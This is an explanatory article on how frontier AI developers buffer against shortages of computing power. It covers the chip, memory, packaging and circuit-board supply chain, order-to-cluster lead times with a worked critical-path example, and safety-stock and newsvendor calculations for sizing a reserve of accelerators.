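# Stockpiling and reserving computing power for frontier AI: buffers, lead times and supply risk

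## What it means to hold a stock of AI computing power

Computing power for AI, or compute, consists of specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use enormous amounts of it and usually have to order it quarters or years ahead from a small number of suppliers. A buffer is the compute, components or contracts for future supply that a buyer holds beyond its expected need, as protection against late delivery or a surge in demand.

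Manufacturers' reasons for keeping spare stock apply only partly to computing power. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and they are useless until installed in a building with enough power. Customers and researchers consume running time, which cannot be stored.

### From the chip factory to the frontier developer

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplications and additions, which it performs in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. The part that does the calculations is a piece of silicon called the logic die. Factories make many dies at once on a silicon disc called a wafer and then cut them apart, so the industry measures factory capacity in wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the logic die, supplies it with data quickly. The final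 step, advanced packaging, joins the two. In the dominant process, CoWoS, the packager mounts both on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

Memory rose from roughly half of the component cost of leading accelerators at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 on the earlier H200.

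Very few companies make any of these parts. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC also runs the CoWoS process. HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These manufacturers' customers are the chip designers, chiefly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Some of the designers have design partners. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's long-running partner, and Marvell and Alchip among the firms that support Amazon.

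Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 those four designers took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. A designer short of logic wafers could therefore outbid a smartphone maker for them, while one short of memory or packaging had almost no buyers outside the group to outbid. Getting more logic wafers this way has since become harder. CNAS found that TSMC's lines for 3-nanometre chips, the generation that Nvidia's newest accelerators need, have run near or even above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance.

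Finished accelerators go mostly to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators, own some of the rest. Several frontier developers, at the end of the supply chain, own few of the chips they use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term cloud contracts (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*), so a given chip stays in its fleet for years.

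The roles overlap a good deal. Google designs accelerators, owns data centres, trains frontier models and rents capacity to outsiders. SpaceX, which owns a frontier developer, now rents part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Holding a stock of compute therefore means different things for different firms. Google can own spare chips, while OpenAI mostly holds rights to use chips that belong to other companies.

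### Chips in place, new chips, and hours of computing

The installed base is the stock: all the accelerators already running. The flow is the number of new ones that arrive each quarter. In most industries with durable equipment the stock dwarfs the flow. In AI it has been the other way round, at least recently. The world's stock tripled in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and the compute newly installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. (Epoch measures both in H100-equivalents, which express every accelerator as a multiple of one widely used Nvidia chip.)

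Those two ratios imply that most of the stock is less than two years old. If the stock at the end of 2024 was 1 unit, a tripling means that 2025 added 2 units and 2024 added 2 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.74. If no chips were retired, the two years together account for 2.74 of the 3 units in place at the end of 2025, or about 91 percent. Epoch AI draws the same conclusion from chip sales: the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. In November 2026, Nvidia alone reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter.

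A buyer that loses access to new chips keeps everything it has, but its share of the world's compute falls quickly. At the pace of 2025, a firm that had a tenth of the world's compute in January and added nothing would have about a thirtieth by December. A reserve of fixed size shrinks at the same rate relative to the world's total. Owners can offset this a little by retiring machines later. CNAS notes that Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it could not buy new servers fast enough.

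An owner can store an accelerator for a month and lose only some of its value, but cannot store the computing time it would have provided. If a cluster of 10,000 accelerators sits idle for a day, 240,000 chip-hours go unused, and if the owner had already planned to use the cluster fully the next day, those hours are permanently lost. The closest an owner can come to storing computing time is to use it for work with a lasting product, such as training a model or running an experiment.

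### Four ways to hold a buffer

Boxed chips, the most literal stockpile, protect against late factory deliveries, price rises and government bans on further sales, but not against a shortage of buildings or electricity. According to CNAS, power was the most common constraint on growth in 2024 and 2025, so a warehouse of accelerators would have helped few developers then. By 2026 the chips themselves had become the tightest constraint, which strengthened the case for storing them. How quickly stored chips can be used depends on whether a site and power are ready. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia’s first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that hyperscalers brought Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor needed. That is probably close to the best case, since hyperscalers are the most practised buyers. An owner who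 still has to find a site and a grid connection will wait far longer.

Spare capacity in running clusters is available almost at once, because the machines already have power, cooling and software. It suits sudden surges in use and equipment failures, and it can cover for a new cluster that opens late. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to CNAS, and no order placed at the start of such a surge could have arrived in time to meet it. The drawback of spare capacity is the cost of machine hours that go unused and can't be saved for later. An owner can recover part of that cost by renting out the spare machines, but they then can't serve as a buffer until the lease ends. In early December 2026, brokers described AI startups that were trying to rent out spare machines, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers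 Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

A third option is to store components, above all memory, which makes sense when one part is scarcer than the others or when a government is about to restrict it. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls closed off that market. The timing suggests stockpiling, though shipment figures can't confirm what the buyers intended. Turning stored components into working computing power takes time. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that a finished accelerator is sold eight weeks after its memory and packaging are used, and twelve weeks after its logic is used. The accelerator must then be installed. The holder also needs the remaining parts and a company to package them, so stored memory is worth little to a firm that TSMC refuses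 to serve or is barred from serving.

Contracts for future output are by far the most common form. The buyer stores nothing but holds a place in the queue. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* describes Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon ordering Nvidia chips years ahead, and Nvidia has in turn signed supply agreements that run to the end of the decade. A contract protects against rival bidders, and against higher prices if it fixes the price. Where buyers have already reserved a factory's whole output, a contract may be the only protection available. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and CNAS points out that latecomers may find no extra capacity at any price. A contract doesn't help before the delivery date, or if an earthquake at the factory or an export ban prevents delivery.

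Holding a stock of computing power also commits the buyer to spending before it knows its own demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. He has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than overbuy.

### A developer's own work as its nearest buffer

Most frontier developers already have a cheaper source of spare capacity than any of these. The same accelerators can answer customers' requests (inference), run research experiments, or train the next model, so a developer short of compute for one task can take it from another.

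In March 2025, OpenAI diverted computing power from research when a new image-generation feature drew far more users than the company could serve. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that OpenAI took "a bunch of compute" from research to keep the feature running, and called this "sacrificing the future for the present", in a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Brockman was arguing for buying more compute, and Gizmodo's writer took the story partly as an excuse for falling behind Google. Even so, the episode shows how computing power assigned to research can serve as a buffer when demand rises too quickly for any supplier to meet it in time.

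Smaller shifts are routine. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer use, according to a source who spoke to Axios.

How much compute a developer can free up this way depends on how much it devotes to research. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that long-term, foundational research accounts for the majority of the company's compute and investment. He was answering complaints that the company had deprived such research of resources in favour of ChatGPT, so he had a reason to overstate the share. The same article describes researchers applying to top executives for computing credits, which presumably makes it easy for those executives to reassign capacity. If, for illustration, research and training take 60 percent of a developer's compute and customers take 40 percent, moving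 a sixth of the research and training compute to customers raises serving capacity by a quarter.

A developer cannot always move machines between serving customers and research, however. Where a cloud partner runs the developer's models on the partner's own machines, the developer may have no right to use them for research. The boundary between the uses is also less clear than it was. According to Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, Peter Hoeschele, who ran the data-centre team for OpenAI's Stargate project, told an audience to stop talking about "training versus inference" because the company's models were now ideally running, sampling and training all the time. If training consists largely of running the model, moving hardware between the two should become easier, but there may be less idle time to use. More fundamentally, a research team can give up its machines for a few weeks, but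 giving them up for several quarters sets back the developer's next model.

A company short of compute can also use its customers as a buffer by reducing their access or the quality of what they get. CNAS lists tighter usage limits, higher prices and a lower-quality product among the company's options, along with cuts to research and smaller models. Conversely, a developer that slowed its training of frontier models could use the freed compute to serve customers or study safety. These are the two main uses considered in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

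### Reasons to hold one

Supply is short in late 2026, with some early signs of slack. In August, Nvidia indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of customers' needs in the following year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). It raised its growth outlook again in November. But by the end of that month, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

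The most common reason to hold a buffer is to guard against delays. CNAS notes that Google reportedly could not secure enough manufacturing capacity for its 2026 targets, and that analysts cut their forecast of its output for the year from four million chips to three million. Rising prices are a newer reason. Computing used to get cheaper every year, so buyers gained by waiting. But some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory from which manufacturers also build HBM, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and by spring 2026 renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier. Rents have fallen since then, so the reversal may not be permanent.

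A buyer may also fear that a government will cut off its supply, as happened to Chinese buyers of memory, or that a rival will buy the supply first. Axios reports that Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that OpenAI's purchases of premium supply might push Anthropic towards lower-quality compute. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

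Governments have their own reason to hold compute, because they might want a great deal of it within days during a pandemic or a large cyberattack, and private firms own most of what exists. The United States funds computing for researchers through the National AI Research Resource, but CNAS calculates that the private sector is investing roughly $23,000 in AI for each dollar the programme receives in 2026. In an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum argues that governments should treat compute as a strategic asset comparable to energy reserves or military production.

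## How long it takes to turn an order into a running cluster

Lead time is the time from placing an order to being able to use the goods. It largely determines how big a developer's compute buffer must be, because a developer that runs short has to rely on the buffer until more compute arrives. Suppliers quote a shorter time, which ends when a part leaves their factory. A cluster also needs all its other parts, a finished building, electricity and technicians to get the machines running, so one supplier's quote is a poor guide to when the cluster will be running.

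### Wafers, memory and packaging

An order for accelerators begins with a logic wafer at TSMC, and the wait depends mostly on whether the customer already holds a share of TSMC's output. Manufacturing takes months. Epoch AI allows twelve weeks between logic die and sale, and the wafer has to be processed before that. A customer without a share also has to wait for someone to give up a place or for TSMC to add capacity. Even the largest customers can face this wait when they want more capacity, and CNAS notes that TSMC reportedly refused such requests from Nvidia and Broadcom. Customers have already booked the whole output of a planned fourth factory in Arizona, although construction had not begun by May 2026. In April, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

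The memory makers can start their part of the order at the same time. The queue again matters more than the manufacturing, and HBM lengthens it by using three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300 use as much wafer area as 864 to 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. The density of memory chips has barely improved in a decade, so manufacturers can raise output only by processing more wafers.

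SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030, and Samsung has warned it could last until 2028. Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reports that Jason Chen of the computer maker Acer has accused memory makers of talking up a shortage lasting until 2030 to protect their margins.

Packaging needs both the logic dies and the memory, so it can't begin until both arrive. It was the tightest step in 2023. TSMC has greatly expanded its CoWoS packaging since then, and the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by CNAS, calls it "tight but easing". Shortages can still hold up individual customers, and one reportedly led forecasters to cut their estimates of Google's 2026 output.

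### Circuit boards and servers

Finished accelerators go onto printed circuit boards, the layered sheets that carry chips and the wiring between them. The German manufacturer Würth Elektronik estimates that a board for an AI server has three to five times as many layers as a conventional one. It therefore takes far more material and factory time to make. Few people in AI worried about boards before 2026.

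In April 2026, a Broadcom director said that lead times for boards had gone from six weeks to six months. *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks* (Wang, 2026) put them at more than 20 weeks in June. In November, one board maker told Nikkei Asia that some of its orders now took up to 30 months, and another said it would not fill an order placed that day until late 2028, a wait of about two years. TechRadar's summary of the Nikkei report points out that the 30-month figure came from a single unnamed supplier and is not an industry average.

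These figures cover different products and customers, so they don't form a proper series. Buyers of AI servers probably wait less than the November numbers suggest, because suppliers serve them first. The firms that complained to Nikkei were PC makers, and a market researcher found in July that some board manufacturers had told existing customers they would stop making standard boards in favour of AI work. About six months seems a reasonable planning figure for a frontier developer, with a real risk of a much longer wait. This may not improve soon, as the industry's trade body, the Global Electronics Association, expects no meaningful relief before mid-2028, according to Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026).

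Server makers then assemble boards, accelerators, processors and networking into complete machines. In September, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which builds Nvidia systems for customers, told Martin that Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two. Supermicro had bought stock in advance at its own risk, and this buffer shortened the customer's wait by ten weeks or more. Smaller buyers wait longer, and a director at another large reseller described enterprise customers waiting eight to twelve months for their equipment.

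### The site, the power and the installation

Work on the site can start on the day of the order or years before it. In a 2025 analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of accelerators takes one to two years, and one that draws more than a gigawatt takes one to three. Individual projects vary more widely. xAI finished Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Meta expected its Hyperion cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after it began. Very large sites usually open in phases, so the owner can run the first buildings while the last are still under construction.

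More recent evidence points to the longer end. In August 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that land, power and shell (the completed building without its computers) were often "a couple, two, three years out". A developer that cannot get enough electricity from the grid may need its own power plant. American plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI guessed that AI companies would build theirs in two to three.

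A site lasts for decades, much longer than the chips in it. Nvidia has secured capacity, initially 4.25 gigawatts, at a campus in Portsmouth that SoftBank Energy is developing and OpenAI will use. Nvidia expects to replace the accelerators there several times over 20 years. Each replacement needs new chips, and perhaps new cooling, but no new land or grid connection, so its lead time is much shorter than the original cluster's.

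Installation comes last, and adds the month or so that Kerravala reported for hyperscalers.

### Ordering from a factory and building one

The lead times for parts described so far are for factories that already exist. When those factories are full, a buyer that pays for faster delivery mostly delays someone else's order. Total supply rises only when manufacturers add capacity, which takes years.

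Epoch AI estimates that adding machines to an existing chip factory, or fab, takes about two years. Getting the equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months, and the rest of the time is spent installing it and raising the share of working chips to a good level. The fab must already have the clean rooms. CNAS identifies these as a main reason output responds so slowly, since a speck of dust can ruin a chip and a room clean enough takes years to build. CNAS estimates that a completely new fab takes two to four years to construct, sometimes more. Epoch AI's estimate is four to five years because it includes permits and other preparation.

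Board makers face a similar problem on a smaller scale. The chairman of Unimicron, a large Taiwanese manufacturer, said in the autumn that some key production equipment now took 30 months to arrive, and that waits had lengthened for more than 80 percent of equipment. This figure is separate from the 30 months for boards, which was reported within about a week of it. The equipment delay probably matters more for 2028 and 2029, since a board maker that orders a machine in late 2026 may not be able to use it until the middle of 2029.

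### The critical path

Steps that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest of them, but the times of steps that must follow one another add up. The lead time of the whole project is therefore the length of its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps from the order to the running cluster.

Suppose a developer orders a new cluster on 1 January 2027. The durations below are illustrative, but each falls within the sourced range above if there is one.

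| Step | Can begin after | Months | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | the order | 9 | 1 October 2027 |
| Memory | the order | 8 | 1 September 2027 |
| Packaging | wafers and memory | 2 | 1 December 2027 |
| Circuit boards | the order | 6 | 1 July 2027 |
| Server assembly | packaging and boards | 2 | 1 February 2028 |
| Building | the order | 18 | 1 July 2028 |
| Power connection | the order | 21 | 1 October 2028 |
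| Installation | servers, building and power | 1 | 1 November 2028 |

The durations add up to 67 months, but the cluster opens after 22. Packaging ends in month 11, two months after the wafers, which are slower than the memory. The servers are ready in month 13. Installation waits for the latest of the servers (13), the building (18) and the power (21), and takes one month more:

max(13, 18, 21) + 1 = 22 months

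Only the power connection and the installation are on the critical path. The servers stand in a warehouse for eight months, losing value.

If the developer pays TSMC a premium to get its wafers three months sooner, the servers are ready only one month earlier, in January 2028, because the memory now arrives after the wafers and packaging has to wait for it. The cluster still opens on 1 November, so the servers spend nine months in storage instead of eight.

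Speeding up the power connection by six months gets the cluster running only three months sooner, because the building then becomes the slowest step. Shortening the critical path typically soon makes another path critical, which limits the gains from speeding up any one step.

If a developer already has a building with power, its cluster opens in month 14, on 1 March 2028, and wafers are on the critical path. Paying for faster wafers brings the opening forward by a month, after which memory is the limit. Two companies that buy the same chips on the same day can therefore face different shortages.

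Boards are off the critical path in the original example, where an order for them could take up to 19 months without delaying anything. If it took 30 months, the cluster would open on 1 October 2029, eleven months late, and everything else would sit finished and idle. A small stock of boards would prevent this, and would presumably cost very little compared with the idle accelerators. The cheapest useful buffer may well be a stock of minor parts whose absence could stop the whole project.

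A project with many parallel steps is also late more often than any one of its suppliers, which a calculation with fixed durations doesn't show. If the servers, the building and the power are each 90 percent likely to be ready by a given date, and the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent.

### From a shortage of power to a shortage of chips

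In May 2026, CNAS described how chips had replaced power as the tightest constraint, which meant that for much of the industry, chip supply now determined how long a cluster took to build. The 

change happened quickly. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at only around 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 but were full by the end of that year, as output of AI compute more than tripled annually.

The change reached companies at different times. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said early in 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". A few weeks later Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, named memory in particular.

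CNAS explains why the bottleneck might alternate between power and chips. A company that expects to be short of power doesn't order chips it cannot run, so chip makers see weaker demand and expand less. Once the power arrives, there aren't enough chips, and new chip factories take years to build. Memories of earlier gluts also made chip makers slower to expand. CNAS expected the shortage to last at least through the end of 2026.

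Later evidence extends that date. On Nvidia's August call, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but that supply would limit growth to about 70 percent. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year. When an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, he declined, saying the entire supply chain was challenged. Martin concludes that memory was the largest constraint.

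The shortfall of about $100 billion comes from these percentages. Analysts then expected revenue of about $411 billion for fiscal 2027, so the 30 percentage points between 70 and 100 percent growth were worth $123 billion. In November, Nvidia, with Kress now interim chief executive, raised the growth figure to about 75 percent. It also forecast $130 billion of revenue for the current quarter (Oreskovic 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). That forecast puts fiscal 2027 revenue at roughly $424 billion, with the first quarter inferred from Nvidia's growth rates. If customers still wanted a doubling, the remaining 25 points would be worth about $106 billion. Nvidia had found more supply, but its sales had also grown, so the shortfall in dollars shrank by only about a seventh.

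Even the larger gap, $123 billion of unmet orders, is only about two months of production, since revenue is about $700 billion a year, or $58 billion a month. But suppliers don't spread the shortage evenly across buyers, so a hyperscaler that ordered early may lose no time while a latecomer may get nothing for a year.

Customers' forecasts are also an imperfect measure of need, since buyers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they want. Nvidia also has an interest in describing demand as larger than supply, and the unsold servers and falling rents of late November give some reason to doubt that it is. On 1 December, Kress, again described as chief financial officer after Huang's return, repeated the forecast of 75 percent revenue growth for fiscal 2028 and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook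 After Huang’s Return* (2026). Her claim and the signs of surplus could both be true, because installed machines can be in surplus in some places while the newest ones remain scarce.

### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Lead times may also grow with cluster size. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. A developer that spends less than $30 million can rent what it needs almost at once. One that spends up to about $1 billion buys accelerators and waits around half a year. At $3 billion it needs a new data centre, and at $10 billion to $30 billion it may also need a power plant. At $300 billion it needs new fabs, which take four to five years to build.

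Epoch AI valued OpenAI's compute in 2025 at a little over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI put the date at around 2035.

The delay reaches five years because Epoch AI assumes that investors expand in rounds, waiting to see what one round earns before they pay for the next. The longer wait applies to every round, and the delays add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, which by itself should add only 1.8 years to the lead time.

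Epoch AI does not show its arithmetic, but a simple calculation reproduces the result. In it, each round multiplies the stock by 2.2, starting in mid-2025, and the first round takes a year. Each tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to the length of a round, so a 2.2-fold increase adds about 0.34 years (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34). The five rounds therefore take 1, 1.34, 1.68, 2.03 and 2.37 years.

| Stock | Steady growth | With growing lead times |
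|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | end of 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

The steady path takes 5.3 years and the slower one 9.3.

This result depends on several assumptions. The growth rate is based on one company's spending in two years, about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. The estimate that each tenfold step adds a year is a rough fit to a handful of estimates. Later in the same article, Epoch AI says the increase might be four months "instead of 8 months", which seems inconsistent with the headline figure of a year. The reconstruction above would reach a trillion dollars in mid-2033 if the increase were eight months, and in early 2032 if it were four.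 Epoch AI also assumes that neither political will nor automation shortens the work by much, but mentions Colossus as a reason this could be wrong.

The result depends most on the assumption that each round waits for the one before it. A long lead time delays delivery but need not slow growth. A supplier that takes three years to deliver can still double its deliveries every year if its customers' orders were doubling every year three years earlier. If the rounds overlap like this, the delay is only the 1.8 years by which the lead time has grown, and the trillion arrives in the second half of 2032. Buyers who anticipate the longer waits and order earlier could avoid this delay too.

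The steady and slower paths are identical until mid-2026 and only a few months apart in 2027, so what companies built in 2026 can't settle the dates. It does count against the assumption that companies wait for each round of investment to pay off before committing to the next. Amazon agreed in August to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over the following two years. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with deployments running through 2030. At Huang's estimate of about $60 billion per gigawatt, those systems would cost about $720 billion. That figure is too high for the older, cheaper systems among them, but it leaves out chips OpenAI buys from other suppliers. OpenAI would reach $720 billion in 2030 on the steady path and in 2033 on the slower one, so its plans, at least, follow the steady path, and it made them without waiting for each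 round to pay off.

Neoclouds have also been growing quickly. Nvidia expected the neoclouds it works with to grow from about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 at the end of 2026.

The largest buyers' spending fits Epoch AI's slowdown better. Nvidia expected the capital expenditure of the top five hyperscalers to grow about 1.6 times, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. At that yearly rate, a stock of $15 billion in mid-2025 would reach a trillion in early 2034, not far from Epoch AI's date. Nvidia's forecast of 75 percent growth for itself, after a year in which its sales roughly doubled, also suggests a slowdown. The cause seems to be limited factory capacity, though, rather than investors holding back to see their returns, which is the cause Epoch AI had in mind. Investors ordered more than the factories could make, and the factories had been planned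 years earlier for a smaller market.

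## How large a buffer should be when chips lose value

Businesses have two standard ways to decide how much spare stock to hold. One is based on how uncertain demand and delivery are, and the other weighs the cost of running short against the cost of having too much. Both are harder to apply to accelerators, because the same shortages delay every buyer at once and the rate at which a stored chip loses value has been hard to predict even a few months ahead.

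### Safety stock

Manufacturers call a buffer against running out before the next delivery safety stock. The usual formula for its size is:

safety stock = z × √(L × σd² + d² × σL²)

Here d is the average need per period, and σd is the standard deviation of the need, which measures how far it typically differs from the average. L is the average lead time in the same periods, and σL is its standard deviation. The factor z depends on how sure the buyer wants to be of having enough. For 95 percent assurance, z is 1.645, because a normally distributed quantity stays below its average plus 1.645 standard deviations 95 percent of the time.

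The need can differ from the forecast separately in each of the L periods the buyer waits, so the variance of one period's need, σd², is multiplied by L. A delivery that comes one period late leaves the buyer short by one period's need, d chips, so the variance of the lead time is multiplied by d².

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 accelerators a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The lead time averages four quarters, with a standard deviation of one quarter.

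L × σd² = 4 × 2,000² = 16 million

d² × σL² = 10,000² × 1² = 100 million

safety stock = 1.645 × √(116 million) ≈ 17,700

The developer would hold about 17,700 chips on top of the 40,000 it expects to need while it waits. That is more than five months' need. If delivery dates were certain, σL would be zero and the buffer would be about 6,600.

Most of the buffer in this example therefore exists because chips may come late. Halving the uncertainty in delivery dates would cut it to about 10,500, while halving the uncertainty in demand would cut it only to about 16,800. A developer in this position should pay more for a reliable delivery date than for a better forecast of its own needs.

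### Where the formula fails for AI

The formula assumes that the average need stays the same, but frontier developers' needs grow quickly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year. If the need in the example grows at that rate from 10,000 chips this quarter, the developer will want about 67,000 over the next four quarters instead of 40,000. It can order more to cover the growth it foresees, but a delivery that slips from the fourth quarter to the fifth would leave it short of almost 27,000 chips instead of 10,000. If the need triples over the year, the developer will want about 83,000 chips, and the extra 16,000 it did not foresee would use up nearly the whole buffer.

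The formula also treats each quarter's forecasting error as independent of the last. But if a developer's product succeeds and demand exceeds the forecast in one quarter, demand will probably exceed the forecast in the next as well. If the same error lasts all four quarters, the standard deviation of total need is 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 chips, twice the formula's figure.

A more serious problem is that high demand and late deliveries tend to come together. When the whole industry wants more chips, every developer's need rises and the queues lengthen for all of them. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the standard deviation of the shortfall is roughly:

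√(8,000² + 10,000² + 2 × 0.5 × 8,000 × 10,000) ≈ 15,600

| Assumption | Buffer for 95 percent assurance |
|---|---|
| Delivery dates are certain | 6,600 |
| The standard formula | 17,700 |
| Errors in demand last all four quarters | 21,100 |
| They also coincide with late deliveries (correlation 0.5) | 25,700 |

Sharing a buffer also helps less when delays hit every developer at once. If ten such developers faced independent delays, they would rarely all be short of chips together, so they could hold a common reserve of about 56,000 chips (√10 times one developer's buffer) instead of a combined 177,000 in separate buffers. The rental market provides much the same benefit in normal times. When the delays have a common cause, the saving disappears, and a developer that planned to rent chips to cover a shortage has to compete with all the others trying to do the same.

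Something like this happened in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a search for just 64 H100s or H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory) in which half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis brokers some of these rentals, so it knows the market well but also benefits when buyers feel they must act quickly.

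The normal distribution probably understates long delays as well. In the example, a delivery has only a 2 percent chance of being more than two quarters late, which is hard to reconcile with a board maker quoting a delivery time of 30 months. The calculation also doesn't cover a complete halt in supply.

### Weighing a shortage against a surplus

Economists use the newsvendor rule to decide whether 95 percent is the right target, which the safety-stock formula can't determine. The rule is named after a street seller who must buy newspapers each morning before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and buying too few means losing sales. Accelerators lose value more slowly, but the problem is similar.

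Let Cu be the cost of being one chip short and Co the cost of having one chip too many. Suppose the developer considers adding one more chip to its stock, and let p be the chance that it already has enough. With probability p the extra chip is surplus and costs Co. With probability 1 − p it prevents a shortage and saves Cu. The chip is worth buying as long as (1 − p) × Cu is greater than p × Co, so the developer should stop when:

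p = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose a missing chip costs the developer $24,000 in lost profit over a year. A new chip costs $40,000 and can be resold a year later for $27,200, a loss of $12,800. Adding 8 percent interest, or $3,200, brings the cost of leaving the chip idle for a year to $16,000. The ratio is 24,000 ÷ (24,000 + 16,000) = 0.60, so the developer should accept a 40 percent chance of running short.

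Now suppose scarcity keeps the resale value at $39,200. The idle cost falls to $4,000, almost all of it interest, and the ratio rises to 24,000 ÷ 28,000, or 0.86.

Each ratio corresponds to a value of z, which determines the buffer for the developer in the earlier example. These figures use the standard formula's assumptions and treat the order as a one-time decision.

| Idle cost per chip | Target chance of having enough | z | Buffer |
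|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2,700 |
| $4,000 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 11,500 |
| $1,263 | 0.95 | 1.645 | 17,700 |

The buffer more than quadruples between the first row and the second, although demand and delivery are the same in both. The last row is calculated backwards from the 95 percent target. With a shortage cost of $24,000, that target makes sense only if the idle cost is less than about $1,300 a year per spare chip. With an idle cost of $16,000, the shortage cost would have to be $304,000 per chip to justify the same target.

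That might be possible for a frontier developer. Spread over a year, $24,000 is about $2.74 an hour. By coincidence, this was the price of an H100 in mid-October on an index of actual neocloud transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A developer that can rent a replacement at that price loses at most the rent, but if it can't find one, it loses customers or research time, which could be worth far more. Jensen Huang claimed in February that OpenAI and Anthropic could quadruple their revenues with twice the compute, in a remark collected by CNAS. He was selling them the chips, and it is hard to see why revenue would grow so much faster than capacity. But even a proportional gain would make a missing chip costly for a company whose sales are growing quickly.

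Under the same rule, a developer should hold less than it expects to need if a surplus chip costs more than a missing one, because the ratio then falls below one half and z becomes negative. Dario Amodei's preference for losing some customers over buying too much is reasonable by this logic, because a surplus large enough to bankrupt the company would cost it much more than the chips' loss of resale value.

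A minor part, such as a circuit board, is at the opposite extreme. If it costs $500 a year to keep and an accelerator would sit idle without it, the ratio is 24,000 ÷ 24,500, or 0.98.

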